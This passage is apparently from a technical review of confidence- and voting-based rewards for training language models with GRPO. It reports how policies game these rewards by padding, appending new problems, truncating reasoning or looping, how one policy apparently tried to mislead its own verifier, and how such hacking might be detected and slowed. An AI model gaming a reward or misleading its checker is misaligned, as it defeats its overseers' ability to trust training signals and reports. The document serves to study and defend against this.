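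Zhao and colleagues also used self-certainty as a loss function, so gradient descent increased it directly instead of through GRPO's advantages. This led to reward hacking and a collapse in performance, even though the scorer was always the current policy.

The gradients show why the two methods differ. Let pᵥ be the probability of token v and V the vocabulary size. At a single position, increasing self-certainty directly pushes each logit in proportion to

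pᵥ − 1/V.

This raises the logit of every token with more than the uniform probability and lowers the others, which widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. The change doesn't depend on how the response compares with others for the same prompt. The policy therefore becomes more confident on wrong responses as well as right ones, and it can raise its score without writing anything different.

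With GRPO, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the push on each logit is proportional to

A × (1 − pᵥ) for the sampled token, and −A × pᵥ for every other token,

where A is the response's advantage. The score affects only A. A response with below-average self-certainty becomes less likely, so the update favours some responses over others. If confidence correlates with correctness within the group, that can help accuracy.

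The two methods also behave differently once the policy is nearly certain. With a four-token vocabulary and a sampled token at probability 0.97, GRPO pushes that token's logit by 0.03A, where A is the advantage, while direct optimisation pushes it by 0.72. At probability 0.9997, GRPO's push shrinks to 0.0003A, but the direct push is 0.75. Self-certainty has no maximum, so direct optimisation keeps making the distribution more extreme.

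Direct optimisation of this kind is possible only with an online scorer. A frozen scorer's probabilities don't depend on the policy's weights, so the policy can affect the score only through the text it writes. With an online scorer, training can also affect the score by changing the scorer. GRPO doesn't optimise the scorer directly, but its updates still change it because the scorer and the policy share their weights.

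### Reward models based on human judgement

Zhao and colleagues compare their frozen run to the over-optimisation of learned reward models. These networks are trained to predict which responses people prefer and often stay fixed while the policy trains.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this problem using a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised policies against the smaller ones. The policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, but their scores from the large model eventually fell. Small errors in the imitation mattered once the policies had moved towards responses that exploited them.

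The frozen self-certainty run follows a similar pattern, but its scorer is a weaker measure of quality from the start. A reward model is trained on judgements of quality, whereas a confidence scorer is trained to predict text, so its score is useful only to the extent that predictable text tends to be correct.

Developers can update a learned reward model during training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated their reward models and policies roughly every week with new human judgements. If the current policy has learned a trick that people dislike, training the next reward model on their judgements of recent responses can lower the trick's score.

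An online confidence scorer receives no such correction. It changes only because the policy changes, and the only new information it gets is which responses the policy was already confident about. Results from refreshed reward models therefore give little reason to expect online self-certainty to resist exploitation. Refreshing reward models is also expensive, which is partly why confidence rewards are appealing.

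### Freezing answer labels instead of a scorer

Freezing can have the opposite effect with majority voting, where the most common answer to a problem serves as its label. The current policy can produce the labels, or the starting model can produce them once before training.

| Reward | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Voting with updated labels | Making responses agree on any answer |
| Voting with frozen labels | Giving the starting model's most common answer |
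| Confidence with a frozen scorer | Writing text that the starting model finds predictable |
| Confidence with an online scorer | Writing text that the current policy finds predictable, or making the policy surer of its text |

Updated labels can work in a short run. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way, it scored 0.636 on MATH500, the same as with an answer key. But the policy can also change the labels in its own favour, as it did in the longer voting run by Shafayat and colleagues, where it gave nearly the same answer to every question.

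With frozen labels, a policy gains little by giving every problem the same answer. If the starting model's labels for three problems are 12, 7 and 40, a policy that always answers 7 earns the reward on only one of them. Padding doesn't help either, because the reward depends only on the final answer. Some labels may still be wrong, and training then teaches the policy those mistakes. But the number of wrong labels is fixed from the start, whereas a frozen confidence scorer can give high scores to an enormous range of useless text.

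One experiment seems to contradict this. He and colleagues generated eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, used the majority answer to each as its label, and made 1,024 updates without generating any new responses. The voting reward reached its maximum of 1.0, while accuracy on three separate competition tests fell to zero.

However, this experiment froze the responses as well as the labels. By the end, the policy was learning from responses written by an earlier version of itself, so the updates no longer reflected its current behavior. Each update also used the responses to only one problem, and He and colleagues found elsewhere that such small batches speed up collapse even when the labels are updated. The experiment was meant to test whether repeated updates on a fixed reward would converge, and it doesn't isolate the effect of frozen labels. A fairer test would freeze the labels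 but sample new responses for every update.

### Slowly updated teachers

A slowly updated teacher is a compromise between a frozen model and the current policy. After each update, training moves the teacher's weights a small step towards the policy's:

new teacher = m × old teacher + (1 − m) × policy.

The teacher is frozen if m is 1 and is the current policy if m is 0. If m is 0.99, the starting weights still make up about 37% of the teacher after 100 updates.

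Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use such a teacher to produce answer labels in one version of their method, Co-rewarding. An earlier version, Co-Reward, instead adds a second vote on a rephrased question. According to He and colleagues' formula, a response earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to the rephrased one. This should help when the wording affects the answer, but a policy that gives the same answer to everything would still earn both points.

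A slow teacher makes it harder for the policy to start giving the same fixed answer to every problem. Early in training, the teacher's labels still differ from problem to problem, so a policy that began doing this would lose most of its reward. The teacher would adopt the fixed answer only after the policy had used it for some time, and the low reward gives the policy little incentive to keep using it until then. When the labels come from the current policy, the responses to a problem only have to agree with one another, so the same strategy is rewarded immediately.

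A slowly updated confidence scorer wouldn't create the same barrier. At the start of training, the scorer is the starting model, so text that model predicts with high confidence earns a high score immediately. If the policy then pads more often, the scorer gradually assigns higher confidence to the padding too.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger training runs may need periodic updates to the scorer, or a mixture of frozen and online scoring. They compared only the two extremes, so their results don't show how often to update the scorer or whether any update rate would prevent exploitation.

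## Detecting exploitation without an answer key

A confidence reward rises both when the model improves and when it exploits the reward, so you can't tell which is happening from the reward curve. Researchers could measure accuracy in the published experiments because they had answer keys. Someone who trains on confidence because no answer key exists can examine only the reward and the responses.

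### The reward doesn't track accuracy

Ghimire and colleagues checked whether the reward could be used to detect a collapse. In their three 300-update runs with Qwen2.5-3B, they calculated the correlation between the training responses' average reward and true accuracy over a moving window. The correlation was close to zero on average for self-certainty, the token-entropy reward and mean log-probability. In the self-certainty run, average self-certainty stayed high while accuracy collapsed.

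A moving window hides slow trends and mostly reflects differences between nearby batches, such as how hard their problems are, so reward and accuracy may still have risen together during the first pass through the data. But the result does mean that when the model did unusually badly on a batch, its confidence usually didn't reflect it.

He and colleagues saw a similar divergence with majority voting. The voting reward kept rising while accuracy on separate tests fell, and the reward matched the answer key less and less.

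### Does confidence still separate right answers from wrong ones?

Even if average confidence is uninformative, correct answers might still have higher confidence scores than incorrect ones. Researchers disagree about whether this remains true after training on confidence.

The Mann–Whitney test measures how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It compares every correct answer with every incorrect one and counts how often the correct one scores higher. The rank-biserial correlation is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher minus the share in which it scores lower, so it is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

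Ghimire and colleagues report effect sizes on a different scale. Each equals the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, so 0.5 means no separation. The table converts them, and all four rows use answers to MATH500.

| Score | Model that wrote the answers | Share of pairs | Rank-biserial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Starting model | 0.44 | −0.12 |
| Self-certainty | Trained on self-certainty | 0.59 | 0.18 |
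| Self-certainty | Trained on self-certainty and a process reward model | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Process reward model | Starting model | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Ghimire and colleagues conclude that training on self-certainty makes the model more confident whether it is right or wrong. Jin and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each LiveCodeBench problem after 105 training updates and found that all four confidence rewards had also raised the model's confidence in both correct and incorrect programs. Confidence distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones better in the model trained on test cases.

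In mathematics, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues found better separation after training on self-certainty than after training with an answer key. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the Mann–Whitney test depends only on the order of the scores. Adding ten points to every answer's confidence would not change the result. A model can therefore become more confident in all its answers and still separate correct ones from incorrect ones well, and Zhao and colleagues did observe higher confidence overall. Separation also improved slightly in the collapsed run by Ghimire and colleagues.

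Zhao et al. and Jin et al. both compared confidence training with training on correct answers, but they reached different conclusions. Run length may explain part of the disagreement. The main mathematics runs ended after 58 updates, before the failures seen in longer runs, while the programming models had already lost most of their reasoning by update 105. The task may matter too. One wrong index can break a program while barely changing the model's average confidence, whereas a mistake in a mathematical solution may make the following steps harder to predict. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation by measuring separation throughout a single run on both kinds of task.

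This test can also mislead when used to judge a GRPO reward, because it pools answers to different problems, while GRPO compares only answers to the same problem.

| Problem | Self-certainty of correct answers | Self-certainty of incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 24.0, 24.1, 24.2 | 24.5 |
| Hard | 20.0 | 20.3, 20.4, 20.5 |

Correct answers score higher in 9 of the 16 pairs, or 56%, because the model is more confident on the easy problem and gets it right more often. But within each problem, every incorrect answer scores higher than every correct one, so GRPO would reinforce the mistakes. The reverse can also happen, with correct answers scoring higher within each problem but lower when the problems are pooled. This may be why accuracy rose early in training even though the starting model's pooled result was below 0.5.

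### Signs in the responses

Several measurements can help detect exploitation without an answer key. Each is more useful when compared with its value on the same prompts at the start of training than when read alone.

| Sign | What it can catch | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Average length rises | Padding and added problems | Longer reasoning also raises it. |
| Average length falls | Truncation | More efficient reasoning and the loss of nonsense also lower it. |
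| Repetition ratio rises | Loops | It misses reworded padding and most added problems. |
| More responses reach the length limit | Loops and endless chains of new problems | It misses padding that ends normally, and long-reasoning models may often hit the limit before training. |
| More text after the first final answer | Added problems and unnecessary explanations | It misses truncation and any padding before the answer. |
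| Fewer reasoning words per token | Truncation | Adding other text also lowers it. |
| Entropy falls | Most exploits, since they make text more predictable | Real gains in confidence also lower it. |

Average length can look almost normal during a severe failure. In the programming run with the token-entropy reward, average length rose by only about 11% because the responses were already close to the limit. Jin and colleagues found that in the same run, the average negative log-probability per token fell almost to zero and accuracy dropped from a peak of 16.6% to 13.9%. An average can also stay flat if some responses become longer and others shorter, so it helps to plot the whole distribution.

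The repetition ratio is more specific. When Jin and colleagues trained directly on LiveCodeBench problems, it reached 0.18 with the probability-disparity reward but stayed below 0.05 with the other three rewards. The ratio identifies the run with the worst repetition, but a low value doesn't rule out exploitation in the other three runs, where responses also became much shorter.

Entropy is the least specific sign of exploitation. When the reward is negative token entropy, tracking entropy adds no information. A model's starting entropy isn't a reliable guide either. He and colleagues used majority voting to train base and fine-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families. The base models collapsed sooner, even though they started with higher entropy, which might suggest more room to explore.

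Another possible sign is the KL divergence from the starting model. He et al. recorded a divergence of 0.057 after 600 updates in a voting run that stayed stable, and about twice that in a run that collapsed. A factor of two is too small to suggest a general threshold, especially since useful training also moves the model away from its starting point.

Counting the boxed final answers in each response can also help detect exploitation. A rise in responses with several boxed answers suggests that the model is adding problems. The count would also have shown a rise in responses with no boxed answer when Ghimire and colleagues used a process reward model.

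A response-length curve can show that a model's behavior has changed, but similar curves can have different causes, so seeing what changed requires reading the responses. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), two versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on different process reward models both began to write much shorter responses. After about 30 updates, one model wrote almost nothing, sometimes just blank lines. After about 100, the other still wrote sensible text but stopped too soon. Given |2n − 7| = 3, it correctly split the problem into 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, then ended without solving either equation.

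### A worked diagnosis

If the reward and the average length both rise during training while the repetition ratio stays flat, the model is probably not looping. It could be reasoning for longer, explaining its answers after giving them, or adding new problems.

The first step is to split saved responses at the first boxed answer and measure each part. The table shows invented figures for a typical response. The two later versions have the same length and reward, so their training curves would look identical.

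| Measurement | Early in training | Later, with added problems | Later, with longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens up to the first boxed answer | 480 | 510 | 1,380 |
| Tokens after it | 20 | 890 | 20 |
| Self-certainty up to the first boxed answer | 24.0 | 25.0 | 28.8 |
| Self-certainty of the whole response | 24.0 | 28.8 | 28.8 |

When the model adds problems, nearly all the extra length comes after the answer. Cutting that text lowers the score from 28.8 to 25.0, so the text accounts for 3.8 of the 4.8 points gained since early in training. When the model reasons for longer, the extra length comes before the answer, and cutting the ending leaves the score almost unchanged.

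The second step is to read a few dozen of the endings to see whether they explain the original answer or start new problems, as in the response that turned from remainders to eigenvectors.

The third step is to grade the first boxed answer instead of the last. Accuracy of 15% using the last box but 58% using the first would mean the added text was hiding correct answers, while 15% for both would point to lost ability. If a response has longer reasoning but only one boxed answer, both grading methods give the same result.

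Regrading requires correct answers for at least a sample of problems. If none are available, a rough substitute is to compare the first boxed answer with the answer the model usually gave to the same problem early in training. Frequent agreement suggests that the model is still attempting the original problem in much the same way, though both answers could be wrong.

These steps can't separate useful reasoning from padding when the extra text comes before the answer; that still requires the deletion test. They also wouldn't detect a policy that solved an easier version of the question from the start.

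AI agents could do some of the reading. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several detectors on six training runs whose rewards came from written grading criteria. The detectors read the prompts and responses without seeing the reference labels for when reward hacking began. An agent built for this task, called RHDA, identified the start of hacking most accurately. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, often noticed the hacking but was unreliable about when it began, sometimes flagging it too early because of superficial cues and sometimes only after the shortcut had taken over. The starting point matters because it determines which checkpoint to keep. Confidence rewards may be easier or harder to monitor, since their exploits include both obvious loops and missing reasoning.

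### What a small labelled set adds

A small set of problems with known answers, kept out of training, measures accuracy directly. One hundred problems would be about 1.3% of the size of the MATH training set. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 4.9 percentage points, so a fall to 12% would be obvious, but a fall to 55%, which may be the beginning of a collapse, could easily be chance. Using the same problems at every checkpoint and sampling several answers to each makes smaller changes easier to detect.

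Labels can also be used to test confidence within each problem. He and colleagues track how often the most confident response to a problem is correct, which is closer to what GRPO uses than a pooled comparison. This figure should be compared with the model's overall accuracy, because it rises with accuracy even if confidence is useless. If 60% of all responses are correct and the most confident one is correct on 70% of problems, the reward tends to favour correct answers. If the most confident one is correct on only 50%, the reward tends to favour mistakes, and this may happen before accuracy starts to fall.

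He and colleagues also propose a measure called the Model Collapse Step, which they use to predict how much a model would gain from training with an answer key. It counts how many updates the model can make with majority voting before "reward accuracy" drops below 1%. They say the measure needs no correct answers, but they define reward accuracy as the share of responses for which the voting reward matches the reward from the answer key. Detecting the collapse this way therefore requires an answer key, even though the voting reward itself doesn't.

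The choice of labelled problems matters as much as their number. In the self-certainty runs by Ghimire and colleagues, testing only on programming problems would not have revealed the smaller model's collapse, nor would testing only on competition problems have revealed the larger model's decline on school word problems. A labelled set should therefore include both easy and hard problems, with prompts in the same format as those used in training.

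## What slows or prevents exploitation

The easiest remedies leave the reward unchanged and make training gentler. This tends to delay an exploit without reducing the reward it earns. Updating the scorer along with the policy seems to have the same effect. Other remedies are to stop training early, use fewer problems, or add a signal that doesn't depend on predictability.

### A stronger tie to the starting model

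Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on self-certainty with four different weights for the KL penalty, which ties the policy to its starting model.

| KL weight β | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.809 | 0.598 | 0.081 | 0.390 |
| 0.0001 | 0.793 | 0.616 | 0.090 | 0.364 |
| 0.005 | 0.792 | 0.612 | 0.153 | 0.416 |
| 0.01 | 0.803 | 0.618 | 0.130 | 0.394 |

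The penalty's weight hardly affected the mathematics scores, but the LiveCodeBench score nearly doubled between the lowest and the best setting. The row for 0.005 matches Intuitor's main results exactly, so the main runs probably used that weight and not the 0.0005 in the paper's settings table. The runs in the table ended before exploitation usually appears, so they mostly show that the penalty protects skills the training data doesn't cover. Ghimire and colleagues' long self-certainty run used a weight of 0.005 and still collapsed.

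The penalty is weak against padding, probably because its gradient is much smaller than the reward's. For each sampled token, the penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model with strength β(1 − q), where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If training has made the token more likely, q is between 0 and 1, so the pull is always smaller than β. If one padded rollout in a group of seven scores above the other six, which are tied, its advantage is 2.45. With β at 0.005, the upward push on its tokens is about 490 times β. The penalty can matter once most rollouts contain similar padding and their advantages nearly cancel, but by then the policy already pads most of its answers.

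In the programming experiments by Jin and colleagues, the same penalty weight prevented outputs from running to the length limit but did not prevent short ones. With the penalty, final accuracy was slightly higher when the reward was mean log-probability (14.2% against 13.9% without it) or probability disparity (14.1% against 13.3%), and lower when it was token entropy (12.7% against 13.9%). With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy was 13.0% at step 80 with the penalty and 9.3% at step 200 without it. That gap is hard to interpret because the runs stopped at different steps.

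### Learning rate, rollouts and temperature

A lower learning rate makes each update smaller. Qwen2.5-7B no longer declined early in training when Zhao and colleagues cut the rate to a third, but they trained for only 117 updates. By a crude measure, that moves the policy about as far as 39 updates at the original rate, so we can't tell from this run whether the lower rate prevented the decline or postponed it.

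The evidence on rollouts seems contradictory. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the number of rollouts per problem from 7 to 14, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 0.792 to 0.814 on GSM8K and from 0.612 to 0.644 on MATH500. But in Jin and colleagues' self-certainty runs, more rollouts apparently led to earlier truncation. Responses still averaged over 3,000 tokens after 70 to 80 updates with 8 or 12 rollouts, but were under 1,000 tokens by step 90 with 16.

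Both results make sense if more rollouts help the policy follow the reward more closely. That helps while confident responses tend to be correct, but does harm once they no longer do. A larger group is also more likely to contain an exploit. If 5% of rollouts add a new problem, at least one such rollout appears in 30% of groups of seven and 56% of groups of sixteen. The largest possible advantage also rises, from 2.45 to 3.87. With test cases as the reward, the number of rollouts made little difference, and final accuracy was between 15.3% and 15.6%.

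Jin and colleagues recommend a higher sampling temperature, which would seem to counteract a reward for predictability, along with a moderate number of rollouts and early stopping. Their results support the higher temperature only if training does stop early. With self-certainty, accuracy peaked at 15.8% at a temperature of 1.2, compared with 15.2% at 1.0, but then fell to 11.0%. For all four rewards, the runs at 1.2 ended with lower accuracy than the runs at 0.8.

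Reusing each batch of rollouts is riskier. When Jin and colleagues made three passes over each batch instead of one, the token-entropy run ended at 8.3%, its worst result in any setting. The same change had helped the run with test cases, though.

He et al. made the broadest search, varying temperature, mini-batch size, KL weight and the number of rollouts across five rewards. Training eventually degraded under nearly every setting, and even the most stable combination, apparently tested with majority voting, lasted only about 1,000 updates.

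### Telling the model to stop

An instruction to stop after the answer should discourage added problems at first, but training doesn't reward the model for continuing to follow it. The prompt that Zhao and colleagues used for Qwen2.5-3B tells the model to stop immediately after the boxed answer. The model trained by Ghimire and colleagues had the same instruction in its prompt, yet it went from a problem about remainders to one about eigenvectors.

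For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, Zhao and colleagues shortened the prompt to a request for a step-by-step solution, with no mention of a box or of stopping. Training became stable, but they had also lowered the learning rate and increased the number of rollouts, so the prompt may not be the reason.

A more direct remedy would be to end every rollout at its first boxed answer before computing the reward, so that text after the answer could not earn any. None of these experiments tested this, and a policy could still pad before the answer, delay boxing it, or cut its reasoning short.

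### Stopping before the decline

Since accuracy often rises before it falls, training on confidence could be a short warm-up before training with an answer key. Jin and colleagues tested this by giving 40 more GRPO updates with test cases to models already trained on confidence rewards. The table shows the highest or final LiveCodeBench accuracy they report.

| First reward | Switched at step 50 | Switched at step 105 |
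|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Token entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% |
| Probability disparity | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Mean log-probability | 14.3% | 13.9%, then down to 12.9% |

Training with test cases from the start gave 15.4%. A self-certainty model switched to test cases at step 80 reached 12.5%, so most of the damage happened between steps 50 and 80.

Jin and colleagues conclude that late checkpoints can't recover because the loss of entropy leaves GRPO with too little variety to learn from. This fits the results for self-certainty and for mean log-probability, which left the lowest entropy (about 0.08 at step 105) and was the only reward after which accuracy fell again during the extra updates. It doesn't fit the other two rewards. The token-entropy model had about the same entropy at step 105 as the self-certainty model (0.13 and 0.14), but it recovered almost completely and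 was still improving. Something else must explain why self-certainty did more lasting damage, and the paper doesn't identify it.

The benefit of the warm-up is also unclear. The self-certainty run had already peaked at 15.2% around step 50, so 40 updates with test cases seem to have preserved its accuracy without raising it. No comparison run applied 40 such updates to the original model, so it isn't known whether the warm-up reduced the number of test cases needed.

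Zhao and colleagues got a more encouraging result in mathematics. Training for one pass with self-certainty and then one with the answer key gave 0.672 on MATH500, against 0.644 for two passes with the answer key. The difference is 14 problems out of 500, which could be chance, and GSM8K scores were almost the same. Averaging the two advantages during a single pass gave 0.632 on MATH500, against 0.636 for the answer key alone.

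The best time to stop training varies. In the programming runs, accuracy peaked between steps 30 and 50, while Intuitor's 58-update mathematics runs ended without a collapse. Someone without an answer key would have to choose a checkpoint by looking for warning signs in the responses.

### Training on only a few problems

He et al. found that majority voting is much safer on small datasets. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 updates of 32 problems each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but models trained on 512 or more exploited the reward. The 32-problem and 512-problem results each held for all three random seeds.

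Repetition didn't cause the collapse. The policy saw each problem 600 times in the smallest run and only about once in the largest. He et al. suggest that a small dataset teaches the model isolated answers without changing its general behaviour, and the smaller KL divergence from the starting model fits this.

Accuracy could improve even when the training answers were wrong. In another run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which the most common answer among 64 samples was wrong. After 100 updates, none of the majority answers used in training was correct, but accuracy on two separate competition tests still improved. They also trained directly on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC, a competition test, without answers. Accuracy on both that test and the 2024 AIME rose and then levelled off.

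A simpler explanation may limit these results to voting rewards. Once all the responses to a problem agree, that problem stops changing the policy. With 32 problems, this can happen to the whole dataset early in training. Confidence scores almost never tie, so a confidence reward would keep changing the policy.

Jin and colleagues tested confidence rewards on a fairly small set, the 279 LiveCodeBench problems. Accuracy still declined, but more slowly than on their full training set. On the training problems, it fell from 16% to 10% with self-certainty as the reward and stayed near 14% with token entropy. The paper reports three passes through the data, but 136 updates at its default batch size would be about 31 passes, so the models may have practiced each problem many more times than reported.

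A set of 279 problems is between the sizes that were safe and unsafe for voting, so a smaller set might still work. Neither paper trains on a confidence reward with 32 or 128 problems.

### Adding a judge

A second model might be able to check whether a predictable step is correct, which a confidence reward doesn't measure. Ghimire and colleagues' method, PRISM, combines self-certainty with scores from GenPRM-7B, the frozen process reward model from their other runs.

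The judge's reward is the harmonic mean of two numbers, the lowest paragraph score a and a score c for whether the solution is complete:

2ac/(a + c).

If every paragraph scores at least 0.9 but the solution trails off and gets 0.1 for completeness, the reward is only 0.18. PRISM then calculates advantages separately for the judge's reward and for self-certainty, and adds them:

A = γ · A(self-certainty) + A(judge),

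where γ sets the weight of self-certainty. Separate calculation matters because self-certainty scores may be around 20 or 40, while the judge's scores lie between 0 and 1. Adding the raw scores would let the larger scale dominate.

Suppose one rollout in a group of seven solves the original problem and then adds another, while the other six stop after the first. If the added problem makes that rollout the most confident and the other six tie, its self-certainty advantage is 2.45. If the added problem also contains a mistake that lowers only that rollout's judge score, its judge advantage is −2.45, and its total advantage, 2.45γ − 2.45, is negative whenever γ is below 1. But if the added work is correct and the judge doesn't penalize it, all seven may get the same judge score. The total is then 2.45γ, so correct, predictable padding can still be rewarded.

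With Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM scored 0.823 on GSM8K and 0.636 on MATH500, close to the answer-key model (0.846 and 0.672) and far above the collapsed self-certainty model. Ghimire and colleagues report an average improvement over Intuitor of about 34%, but much of it comes from comparing PRISM with a run that had already failed. The judge alone is a more useful comparison, and PRISM beat it by about eight points on GSM8K and less than two on MATH500.

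When the judge's scores were the only reward, the policy stopped boxing its answers. Ghimire and colleagues wanted to avoid writing rules by hand for each task, so they did not penalise missing boxes. Instead, they kept self-certainty in the reward because they found that it encouraged the model to follow formatting instructions. Each signal therefore compensates for a weakness in the other, but training the 3-billion-parameter model requires running a 7-billion-parameter judge.

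### Asking the policy to check its own answer

Some answers are easier to check than to find, so a policy might be able to judge its own work. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding that 3, 5 and 20 make 35 may take several attempts, but checking 20 + 3 × 5 takes one calculation.

Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote a solution and then, when given a second prompt, judged whether the solution was correct. This yes-or-no verdict was the reward. Both models solved more new puzzles than when they were trained with mean log-probability as the reward. Padding doesn't directly raise the verdict reward, because the verdict isn't an average over tokens.

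The policy could still mislead its own check. Around step 200, the verifier's verdicts matched the true results less often, which He and colleagues interpret as an attempt to exploit the verifier. Agreement then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of puzzles solved kept rising. Agreement only slightly above 50% would be poor for a yes-or-no check, so the rising share of solved puzzles is better evidence that the model was learning.

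The method also depends on how well the model follows instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. A version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

He and colleagues group self-verification with external rewards such as compilers and proof checkers. But in this experiment the policy grades its own answers, so its grading can change during training. Countdown is also unusually easy to check, since a few lines of code could grade it perfectly. Checking a long proof may be nearly as hard for the model as writing one.

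### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. argue that rewards based on a model's own outputs always raise accuracy and then lower it, and that tuning changes only when this happens. Their theory doesn't establish a claim this strong. It predicts that voting makes the policy settle on its initial majority answer to each problem. If so, accuracy should end up at the level of the initial majority vote, which is often higher than the starting accuracy and certainly not near zero. Their stable runs on small datasets are also exceptions to the claim.

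How long training works before it fails depends heavily on the starting model. He et al. trained seven models on voting with settings chosen to speed up collapse, and they lasted between 14 and 195 updates before collapsing. In a separate comparison, Qwen2.5-1.5B failed by step 200, but when a version fine-tuned on reasoning samples was used, the rewards stayed mostly accurate until training ended.

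Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for both the dataset-size effect and the differences between models. The theory covers majority voting on problems with two possible answers, + and −. Problem i has a logit

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where a higher logit makes + more likely. The number uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, while v is shared by all of them and λ sets its influence. A language model might have many such shared directions, such as a general preference for a particular number.

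With three votes per problem, the average push towards + is F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of +. The push is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so voting strengthens whichever answer is ahead. For N problems and a learning rate η, each logit changes at the rate

(η/N) · F(zᵢ) + ηλ² · (average of F over all problems).

The first term makes the model more confident in the answer it already favours on each problem, and it weakens as N grows because the problems share the updates. The second term moves every problem in the same direction and doesn't depend on N. If the model favours + on half the problems and − on the other half, the second term starts at zero. But a small imbalance grows while the model is still uncertain on most problems, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79. With more problems, p takes longer to leave that range, so the imbalance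 has more time to dominate.

The result is a sharp threshold, which was about 536 problems in simulations where λ was 0.1 and the model initially gave its preferred answers a probability of 62%. Well above that number, every problem ended with the same answer. The figure resembles the threshold that He and colleagues found, but Ding chose λ, so it isn't a prediction about language models. When the initial probability was above 79%, no answers changed, even in runs ten times as long.

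Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compare two sums of three digits. In one version, the network processed each input twice, with the two halves swapped the second time, and subtracted the results, so any change that favoured the same answer for every input cancelled out. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed. When Ding put a sufficiently strong shared direction back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that the shared direction caused the collapse in this network.

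Confidence gave less protection in the Transformer than in the simpler model. According to the theory, the most confident ordinary network should almost never have collapsed, but it did in 17 of 42 runs. Another remedy rewarded the network for using both answers equally often across problems. A strong enough reward kept the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on an arbitrary rule that used both answers. Ding defines collapse as agreement on a single answer, which excludes these runs even though the network could no longer do the task.

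Collapse under voting is therefore not inevitable, but depends on the number of problems, the model's initial confidence and how much the problems influence one another. However, the theory has not been tested on a language model, and it does not cover confidence rewards. Its policy chooses an answer without writing any text, so it cannot add filler, truncate its reasoning or pose easier problems. The closest match in a language model is the policy that Shafayat and colleagues trained, which gave nearly the same final answer to every question.

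If the same reasoning extends to padding, the habit could spread on 32 problems about as fast as on 7,500, because the shared term doesn't depend on N. Under voting, problems with different preferred answers push the shared direction in opposite ways, and these pushes cancel at first. But a habit such as adding another problem after the answer can raise the confidence score on almost every prompt, so the pushes would add up from the start. Training on self-certainty with both dataset sizes, for the same number of updates, would test whether dataset size affects how fast padding spreads.
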